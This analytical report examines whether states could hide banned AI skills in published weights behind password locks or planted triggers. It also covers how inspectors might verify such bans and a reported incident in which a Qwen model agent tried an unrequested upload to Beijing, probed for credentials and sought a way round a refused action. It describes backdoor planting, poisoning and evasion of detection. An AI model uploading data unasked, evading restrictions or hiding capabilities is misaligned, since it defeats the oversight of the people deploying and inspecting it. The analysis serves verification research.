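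One of the tested models closely resembles the chemistry example. This version of Google's Gemma 2 answered multiple-choice questions competently with a password and almost at random without it. The method could not find the password, but the group of ordinary multiple-choice questions was 12.7 standard deviations above the average, so an inspector could see that something unusual happened whenever the model answered such questions. Of all the searches described here, this is the most direct evidence that inspection can detect a locked skill without the password.

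Such a difference would still be hard to use as grounds for an accusation, because an honest state that had removed chemistry from its model would produce the same kind of difference. A model given extra training on exam questions might also stand out, just as fine-tuning alone set off Soopal and colleagues' probe. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt about one of their other results, on a model that cheats at coding tasks.

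If the ordinary prompts included many chemistry questions, the reference would learn to imitate the suppressed answers, and the difference would shrink. An inspector who knows which skill the treaty bans can avoid this by leaving questions about it out of the prompts.

If a state had adapted a public model for its release, the original would serve well as the clean relative, but if it had trained its own model from scratch, the inspector would need a substitute. Haselhorst and colleagues got strong results on two suspect models with a reference that shared only the same base family, although they warn that two independently trained models are bound to differ in how they refuse requests. All their suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether the imitation works as well on much larger models.

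Training the Harry Potter model to evade the comparison made its backdoor work less than half the time, down from every time. This is encouraging, because a state needs its trigger phrase to work reliably, but the experiment tested only one backdoor and one way of evading the comparison.

### Backdoors from someone else's data

If inspectors find a phrase that changes how a published model behaves, the state might truthfully reply that it knew nothing about the phrase. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post.

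Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much harmful training text it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Around 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to tamper with.

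Producing gibberish takes no skill, so this doesn't show that an outsider could hide a state's chemistry knowledge behind a trigger in the same way. In a second experiment, which came somewhat closer, the researchers added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of a model with 8 billion parameters, and the trigger then made it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. This kind of backdoor unlocks an ability the model already has, and a supplier of fine-tuning data could plant it without the developer's knowledge.

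The model would break a capability ban either way, but the origin greatly affects what the inspectors can accuse the state of. The published weights alone would not establish the origin, because the evidence would be in the training data, which the state may not have released.

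## What has been observed in models already released

In the experiments on locked models and planted triggers, the researchers knew what the flaw was because they had built it in. With a commercial release, outsiders have to work out what the developer did from the weights and the model's behaviour. Several groups tried this in October 2026, after a popular Chinese model did something that looked very much like spying.

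### The upload to Beijing

The Chinese technology company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 24 August 2026. By late October, people had downloaded the model more than three million times (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, posted by the Canadian AI company Cohere on 26 October, describes how the model tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing during a test.

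Cohere was running Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as an agent, meaning that it could type commands on a computer as well as write text. The task was to write a rule that detects malicious downloads. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model instead looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address and check whether the upload had worked. The test machine had no internet connection, so no data left it.

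Just before this, the model had concluded in its written reasoning that it would not use any tools. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) reports that the reasoning also referred to an exchange that had never happened. Cohere found this fault in about 1 percent of first replies from Qwen3.8 but could not connect it to the upload.

AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) points out that Cohere competes with Qwen and sells its own models to governments as a "sovereign" alternative. Cohere therefore had a commercial reason to make the incident sound alarming. But it also said that it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and it released the raw logs and a script so that others could check. Le Recul reported on 31 October that Alibaba had not answered questions from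 The Register or VentureBeat. A denial would have been weak evidence, since Alibaba would presumably deny a backdoor whether or not it had planted one.

### Whether it happens again

A backdoor is useful to its owner only if the trigger works reliably, so repeating the test is a natural way to check for one. When Cohere ran the same prompt again from a clean start, the model wrote a correct detection rule. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across all of Cohere's tests.

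The clean re-run is almost no evidence about whether the model has a rare random behavior. At a rate of one in 100,000, you would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The re-run is evidence against a reliable trigger in the prompt, because the same prompt should have set off the behavior again. A trigger could still be in text the model wrote earlier in the first run, which would differ in the second.

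Rare behavior can still matter in practice. Constantin reports Cohere's estimate that if agents on a busy service take 10 million turns a week, up to 100 of those turns could include such a call.

To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the start of its own network command and sampled hundreds of continuations, a technique called prefilling. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the model directed the command to an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to grab credentials, although there was nothing at that address in its test environment.

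Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk. The share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. A download command is incomplete without an address, so a model asked to finish one will naturally write an address. If both pairs of figures are shares of all continuations, the proportion of addresses on the watchlist doubled, from about one in eight to one in four, while the share of continuations naming a watchlisted host rose 46-fold.

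Critics made a broader version of this complaint, arguing that prefilling steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site TechCrunch. They are right that prefilling doesn't measure frequency, but it is still a reasonable way to search for conditions that bring a behaviour out. Cohere also says the original upload happened without prefilling.

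The security company Zenity later repeated the prefilling experiment on 93,000 command completions. A smaller model from the same generation, Qwen3.8-27B, produced the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions, or about 0.8 percent, and two older Qwen3.6 models never did. In a separate rerun, published with a record of every step the models took, Flash-Next made up web addresses in five of twenty runs and the 27B model in three of twenty. Only a few of the requests went to the Alibaba host. None of 170 runs contained an upload, which rules out a rate much above 2 percent per run, but that is too few runs to test a figure as low as Cohere's.

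Outsiders can fairly easily get the model to invent web addresses again. The upload that caused the alarm is much rarer, and these reruns did not reproduce it.

### Where the requests went

If Alibaba had planted an instruction to send data back to the company, the model should keep choosing a destination that Alibaba controls. Check Point, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, tested this in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) by replaying the incident 64 times. Each replay started from the recorded command, cut off after the test string and before the destination.

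*The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the model filled in 52 different hosts, some invalid and some that looked like addresses on the local machine. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed destination, and nobody can collect data at an address that doesn't work. Check Point also replayed the run from an earlier point and swapped the order of two download tools in the command that checks whether they are installed. This trivial change altered how often the model then wrote a network command.

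Wes stresses, and Check Point acknowledges, that the replays all begin after the model has started using a tool, so they can't show how often an ordinary request leads to that point. They provide evidence about the upload's destination but very little about why the model began uploading. Wes judges that the evidence supports a finding of unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and recommends not giving the model broad autonomy in the meantime.

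The original destination is also less incriminating than it first seems. Le Recul reports that the Beijing storage address did not exist and that someone else could have claimed it. Whoever claimed it might have received later uploads, so the habit is a security risk even if Alibaba never intended it. Alibaba runs the cloud service and might learn something from failed requests, such as which machine sent them, but that would be little to gain from planting a backdoor.

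A team writing in the newsletter Forum AI examined what information such requests would carry. They ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times with the network blocked, and returned a fake refusal when it requested a web page. In 74 runs the model tried an Alibaba proxy, a server that fetches pages for others. None of the 74 addresses contained any part of the page the model was trying to fetch, so Alibaba would not have learned what it was reading. In 47 runs, though, the model sent the page's full address to a different, public service that fetches pages for AI agents. Sending the full address there rather than to Alibaba would be a poor way to tell Alibaba what users read.

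### What training may have left behind

Researchers cited by TechCrunch quickly settled on a training quirk as the likelier explanation. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account based on the TechCrunch story, explains how such a quirk could arise. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated computer environments and reward them for completing tasks. If many of Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same by default, and might occasionally do it unasked.

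Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that his company's models had also developed strange behaviors in training simulators. Qwen also behaved oddly in ways unrelated to Beijing. Constantin describes an offline test in which Qwen tried to create a disk in memory without administrator rights and, when the system refused, looked for a way around the restriction.

If the training explanation is right, the behaviour should appear in models trained on those simulations and not in earlier ones. The evaluation company Vals AI searched its own test logs and found requests to the Alibaba proxy from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models. Some of the invented addresses contained dates from a period when the models may have been going through reinforcement learning. The 74 proxy addresses in the Forum AI test all followed one template, which the model seems to have memorised.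 Le Recul reports that Vals AI found no evidence of Qwen models maliciously contacting China or trying to extract sensitive data.

This is good evidence that the habit came from training, but weaker evidence that it was an accident. A deliberately planted backdoor would also first appear in some generation of models, and the planted examples could leave memorised traces, which Microsoft's trigger scanner relies on.

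Forum AI's researchers used the open weights to identify neurons (individual units of the network) involved in the proxy requests. Switching these off while the model was reasoning made no clear difference, with requests in 17 of 128 runs compared with 14 otherwise. Switching them off while the model generated the address stopped the requests completely. The model's reasoning usually included a plan to try a cache or mirror (a stored copy of the page), but it never mentioned Alibaba, whose address appeared only in the command.

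That changes how to interpret the gap between reasoning and action. In the Cohere incident, a model wrote that it would use no tools and then tried to upload a file, so it seemed to be concealing a plan. The 27B model probably had no plan about Alibaba to conceal. This finding may not apply to the upload, which involved a different model and a different kind of request, and a planted habit could also take effect as a model produces its output, without an earlier plan. In either case, a safeguard that read only the reasoning would have missed both behaviors.

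Training records could tell us much more about the cause than any number of reruns. An accident would be the natural explanation if the records showed thousands of routine tasks that ended with a file in Alibaba's cloud, but the result would be very hard to call a quirk if they showed examples that rewarded unrequested uploads only when some unusual cue appeared. However, the *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave the company zero for explaining how it acquires its training data. Willison (2025) had already pointed out, when discussing the earlier Qwen 3, that without access to the training data nobody can conclusively rule out that an open-weight model would add backdoors to the code it writes.

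The available evidence suggests that an accident is considerably more likely than a backdoor. The destination of the requests kept changing, Alibaba would have gained very little from them, and the version history fits a change in training. According to Bot Mutiny, an early sceptic who went through Cohere's logs reached a similar view. The sceptic judged the evidence strong that Qwen invents suspicious addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted anything.

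### How a hidden skill would differ

The Qwen case concerns how a model behaves rather than what it can do, since any capable coding agent can upload a string with one ordinary command when asked. Even proof that Alibaba had planted the behaviour would not show that a developer can hide a body of chemistry knowledge in published weights and keep it hidden through fine-tuning.

Cohere published its report nine weeks after the model's release, and users had been catching Qwen3.8 models contacting an Alibaba host since mid-September. They noticed because the models acted without being asked and the requests showed up in logs. This quick discovery is no reason to expect that people would find a locked chemistry skill, which does nothing until someone types the phrase, and the state would do that on its own computers. With three million downloads, someone is much more likely to notice odd behavior,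 but only slightly more likely to guess a long random phrase.

If the phrase were known, the chemistry case would be much easier to judge than the Qwen case. A model might learn to save files in the wrong place from messy training environments, but it is hard to see how they would teach it to fail at chemistry until it reads four particular words, and to ignore similar ones. Anyone who knew the words would also clearly benefit. An outsider could have introduced this behavior through the training data, but would need some reason to make a state's model worse at chemistry for everyone else.

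An inspector without the phrase has less evidence than the people who studied Qwen, who had a recorded action to replay. The inspector has only a low exam score and perhaps a sharp improvement after fine-tuning. A failed attempt to delete the skill would also explain these results.

### Why few confirmed cases would be weak evidence

None of the groups that examined Qwen confirmed a planted backdoor or a concealed skill. The absence of a confirmed case is some evidence that developers don't hide things in released models, but its strength depends on the chance that someone would have found and proved a real case by now.

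Take some made-up figures. You start with a 5 percent suspicion that a particular release conceals a skill. If outsiders would have had an 80 percent chance of exposing it, their failure to do so should lower your suspicion to about 1 percent. If the chance was only 10 percent, your suspicion should barely move:

Pr(hidden | nothing confirmed) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 0.045

The lower chance seems closer to the truth for a carefully locked skill. In the UK auditing game, inspectors who knew what kind of concealment to look for missed it in one of two locked models, even after they were allowed to train them. Ordinary tests of released models are less thorough, because testers only ask questions and record the answers.

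Deliberate concealment is also hard to confirm. The Qwen case drew a great deal of public attention, and outsiders had the weights, the logs and a script to reproduce the behaviour, but they still could not establish what Alibaba had intended. A real case of concealment might therefore be recorded for years as an unexplained quirk or a botched deletion. Other developers can also alter a model after its release, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a flaw. Bot Mutiny cites a count of more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, and a flaw in one of those might have nothing to do with Alibaba.

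The absence of reported cases can only lower the initial suspicion of concealment or leave it roughly unchanged, so it is also a mistake to cite that absence as proof that a state hides capabilities well. Past releases may also be a poor guide to how states would behave under a treaty, because states have little reason to hide a capability from inspectors when no agreement provides for inspections.

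## Whether a state could use this to evade a ban

Suppose a treaty bans models that can help make chemical weapons, and a state that has signed it wants to keep the skill anyway. Publishing a locked model would get the state round the ban only if four things held at the same time:

- The weights pass inspection. This is quite possible, since the inspectors in the UK game let one of the two locked models go even though they could train it.
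- The skill survives other people's fine-tuning. This is the most doubtful condition, because correct answers from the right subject restored most of the locked skills in published tests, though not with every method or every lock.
- The trigger stays secret in use. This is plausible while a few people type it on the state's own computers, and less so as more people learn it.
- The scheme serves the state better than a secret closed model would. No experiment on models can test this, and it depends mostly on what else the treaty monitors.

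The first three conditions have to hold for as long as the ban matters, because people keep their copies of the weights. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Haselhorst and colleagues' attempt to evade detection, for example, made their backdoor much less reliable.

### Why a pass can't certify absence

To certify that a model has no hidden capabilities, inspectors would have to show that no prompt or modest amount of retraining could reveal one. They can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and retraining runs, so they would need a method that detects hidden capabilities by examining the weights. The theorems on undetectable backdoors rule out a method that works for all networks, and the blind tests showed how often current methods go wrong on ordinary language models.

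Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's AI work. They name three difficulties in testing another country's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. They write that even if engineers solve the first two, it may remain impossible to test for many important properties because the science of testing AI is still young. A commentary in the national security publication War on the Rocks similarly argues that a model with a hidden trigger can pass leading safety benchmarks.

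Inspectors may also need to test more than the weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge quoted in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, says much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software around a model that lets it use files and run code. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model does not possess a skill if the prompt has to supply it, but a state breaking a ban has no reason to avoid such prompts. It can give the model reference works, other software and expert help, and the combined system may do things that the weights alone cannot.

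A certificate would cover only the file that the inspectors tested, too. The state could teach its own copy more chemistry the next day.

### Why published weights are still easier to check

Before inspectors can test a closed model, they have to know that the file they are given is the one the state actually uses, and the state wants to let them test it without giving them a copy. One proposal is Confidential Computing, which uses hardware that runs only a program both sides have approved and reveals only the result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, but they expect that attackers could break the current versions.

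Publishing the weights removes most of this problem. Examiners can confirm that they all have the same file by comparing a short digital fingerprint, and nobody has to keep the weights secret. But examiners still can't tell whether the state uses that file at home.

Open weights also attract many examiners. If each of *k* teams has an independent chance *p* of exposing a locked skill, the chance that at least one succeeds is

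1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If twenty teams inspect a model independently and each has a 10 percent chance of finding the hidden capability, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will find it. But if all twenty use the same three tools, and the lock defeats those tools, they do no better than one team. Likewise, if each team independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging a model that has no hidden capability, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will flag it.

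So extra examiners help mainly when others can check what they find. If one team finds a phrase that unlocks the skill, the other nineteen can type it in and see the result, whereas a high score from a probe is open to interpretation.

The risk of exposure also accumulates over time. If, to use another invented figure, each year brings a 10 percent chance of a method that exposes the lock, the chance that it stays hidden for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The state can't withdraw the copies or repair the lock in them, so the lock has to withstand every method invented while the ban lasts.

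How much the risk of later discovery deters a state depends on how far ahead its leaders look. Exposure in year nine won't undo anything the state did with the hidden capability in year one, and the officials who approved the scheme may have retired by then. Although late discovery is a real threat to a state that breaks a ban on helping to make weapons, it does little to protect everyone else.

Even so, I can't see a respect in which keeping the same file closed would make it easier to check.

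### Why hide a skill in public at all

A state that can train a model in secret has little reason to put a locked skill in a public file. It would first have to train a model that has the skill, and it could then keep that model on a guarded server and publish one without the skill. The secret model would need no lock or secret phrase, and outsiders would have no copy to experiment on. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about a hidden model they should be testing.

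One reply is that published weights can spread across borders. In a report on Chinese models, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) describe how a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and built into other products whose makers don't disclose where it came from. Someone abroad who knew the trigger phrase could use a copy already there.

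The spread of copies is a modest benefit for a hidden skill, because the state needs only one working copy and already has it. It matters far more for sabotage, where the trigger has to be in the victim's copy to do any harm. Much of the public worry about Chinese open models concerns how they behave inside other people's systems. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a state would have a motive to hide chemistry skills in them.

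A better reply is that hiding the capability in a published model gives the state deniability. A state caught with a secret weapons model would struggle to explain it, but one whose published model behaves oddly can blame a failed attempt to delete the capability, or poisoned text that someone else put on the web. It could also claim that someone altered the model later, though the fingerprint of the original upload would show whether that was true. These excuses become much less convincing once somebody finds the trigger phrase.

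The strongest reply seems to be that the treaty itself could encourage a state to hide a banned skill. If inspectors watched every large computing site, the state might be unable to train a second large model in secret, and hiding the skill inside the model it declared could be its best option. Harack and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a state submits a locked model for inspection. A treaty that counted chips carefully but accepted ordinary test scores would push cheats towards locked models.

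Even then the state could submit the model privately and leave it unpublished. It would publish only if the treaty required it or if it wanted the other benefits of an open release. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists several that China gets now: Chinese technology in workflows around the world, possible business for its cloud companies, attention that helps start-ups find investors and staff, and pressure on the prices of American rivals. All of these depend on foreigners being willing to run the models, so a state that benefits greatly from publishing would lose a lot if someone found a locked weapons skill in its model.

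Developers in China now openly publish models with some dangerous skills. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. No ban gave Zhipu a reason to hide the skill, so its openness is weak evidence of what a state would do under a ban.

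### Evidence about how the model was made

Both verification reports look well beyond the finished weights. Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks:

1. The developer produced the declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
3. Known computing sites are not doing large amounts of undeclared work.
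4. There are no large hidden sites.

Most of the research on locked models concerns the second check. A regime is only as reliable as its weakest check, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit the check least likely to detect the violation.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of assurance for these checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States would confidentially declare their weights, data and code. The table shows how the main kinds of evidence apply to the locked chemistry model.

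| Evidence | What it could add | Where a state could withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial re-runs of training | A link between the published file and the declared data and code | It could refuse a shared site for the re-runs, or declare a false history |
| Training data | Examples that teach the model to fail at chemistry | It could leave them out of the declaration |
| Training code | Signs that training rewarded wrong answers, and the source of the random numbers | It could declare different code |
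| Computing sites | Whether there was room to train a second, secret model | It could keep chips or whole sites off the register |
| Staff | Who ordered the lock, and perhaps the phrase itself | It could tell very few people |

Inspectors can check the other declarations by re-running parts of the training. They start from a saved stage, repeat the next stretch with the declared data and code, and see whether the result matches the next saved stage. Published weights help because the declared training must end at exactly those weights. If the state trained the model a little more without declaring it, the declared training would not produce the published weights, so inspectors should always re-run the last stretch.

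The re-runs need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Detecting data and code designed to fool a partial re-run is also an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

Small amounts of training are a weak point throughout. Baker and colleagues deal with work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. They consider a rule on 90 percent of a model's training data to be within reach, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a state could break the second rule with very little computing. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in their largest model took up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. If those documents were of average length, a random sample of 100,000 documents would have about a 15 percent chance of including even one, and a sample of a million about 80 percent. Someone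 would then have to recognise it. (Locking a whole subject would probably take many more examples than teaching a model to produce gibberish, which should help the inspectors.)

Monitoring chips and data centres makes it harder to train a large secret model, but it too would not reliably detect someone fine-tuning a finished one. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states allowed it. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find.

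Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. The second view seems safer for a locked skill, because only a handful of the hundreds of people who may work on a large model would have to know the phrase.

Whistleblower programmes could start fairly soon, but Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

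### When only the random numbers differ

In some of the networks the theorems cover, the honest and backdoored versions differ only in the source of the random numbers, so evidence about that source is more useful to an inspector than the weights. This suggests that inspectors should also ask for such evidence, although that is an inference from the theorems and not a finished treaty proposal.

An ordinary re-run wouldn't provide that evidence, because it would start from the numbers the state handed over. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed having a trusted party supply them. Alternatively, two rival states might each commit to a secret list of numbers and then combine the lists, which gives a random result as long as one of them drew its list honestly. The states would have to do this before training, so this method can't help with models that are already public.

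The argument is weaker for today's language models, because a lock is more likely to come from the training examples or from direct changes to the weights. Inspectors of those models should first ask for the training data and the full history of the weights file.

### What a treaty could ask for instead

Negotiators could replace the claim that "the model lacks this skill" with one that inspectors can test, such as "this much training does not bring the skill out". Inspectors would fine-tune the model for an agreed number of steps on agreed kinds of data, and would clear the chemistry model only if its exam score then stayed below some limit.

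Judging by O'Brien and colleagues' results, a few thousand steps would be a reasonable length for the test. That is more than enough to undo protections added after training, but fewer than their filtered models withstood. However, those models were small, and a much larger model with nothing hidden might learn chemistry faster and fail. A model with a hidden capability would still pass if its lock happened to resist the agreed methods.

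This kind of test has a diplomatic advantage because inspectors don't have to decide why the skill is there. A model with a locked skill and a model with a botched deletion both fail, and the state has to fix the model or keep it private. Inspectors have to run the test before publication, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The state would therefore have to show them the weights early, which is easier to accept if it plans to publish them anyway.

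Under the treaty, inspectors could also report their level of confidence. Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier will never be completely certain, and suggest that 90 percent confidence may be enough. Because a published weight file stays the same, inspectors could test it again whenever a new method appeared and revise their confidence level.

Inspectors who suspect a particular model need a way to examine it more closely. Arms control has challenge inspections, which a member state can request when it suspects a particular violation. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings that would serve a similar purpose. The verifier could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks on a narrow point, call for a temporary pause at some computing sites, or impose partial penalties. For the chemistry model, the verifier might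 start by asking about the low exam score and requesting the chemistry part of the training data.

The state might refuse to hand over records. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume that refusal indicates a violation, as nuclear agreements do. How much a refusal should count depends on how often honest states refuse. In the invented test from earlier, a positive result left an 8 percent chance that a model was hiding something. If guilty states refused 80 percent of the time, and honest ones refused 20 percent of the time to protect trade secrets, a refusal would raise that chance to about 27 percent. If honest states refused only 4 percent of the time, the chance would rise to about 65 percent. Good protection for trade secrets would therefore make a refusal much stronger evidence.

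### The cost of a false accusation

A state wrongly accused of hiding a skill can't prove that no secret phrase unlocks it. Complete training records would be its best defence, so an honest state has some reason to keep them and to agree beforehand on how inspectors may see them.

The possible consequences are serious. Baker and colleagues' list of enforcement options runs from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attacks. If *F* is the harm of taking a step against an honest state and *M* is the harm of letting a real violation pass, the step is worth taking when the probability of a violation, *p*, satisfies

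*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If sanctions against an honest state would do nine times as much harm as a missed violation, inspectors should be at least 90 percent sure of a violation before recommending them. If a request for records would do only a twentieth as much harm as a missed violation, they need to be only about 5 percent sure. One positive test leaves an 8 percent probability of a violation, which would justify asking for records but not imposing sanctions. Negotiators would disagree about the size of these harms, but the calculation shows why a treaty needs several standards of proof.

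False accusations also make later ones less credible. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times already treats security claims about Chinese open models as a campaign to frighten customers. In its article *GT investigates*, Gao and Huang (2026) present such claims as part of an American effort to sideline Chinese AI. If a public accusation against a model proved false, the newspaper would have a real example to cite, and people would be more likely to doubt a later accusation with better evidence.

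### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

As of early December 2026, the published results of the talks between the United States and China include nothing close to this. In July the two countries and nineteen other Asia-Pacific economies signed a statement supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

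In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). They also agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also planned to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing these methods is the most useful of the steps for dealing with locked skills, because a treaty that relied on fine-tuning tests would need both governments to accept the same tests.

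Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how that rule would work. A ban on capabilities would be harder to check than the military rule, and nothing reported from the meetings commits either country to such a ban or to letting the other inspect its models.

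American policy towards Chinese open models has hardened. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that, shortly before a conference in early November, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. In a report published the day after the Shenzhen summit ended, the House committees found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

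China may also publish fewer model weights in future. Webster argues that the government could stop companies from releasing them and has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The House committees cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If China restricted access, inspectors would lose the advantages of a public file and would first have to get access to a closed one, which is a harder problem.

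Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions that import duties and the tariff truce were left for that meeting.
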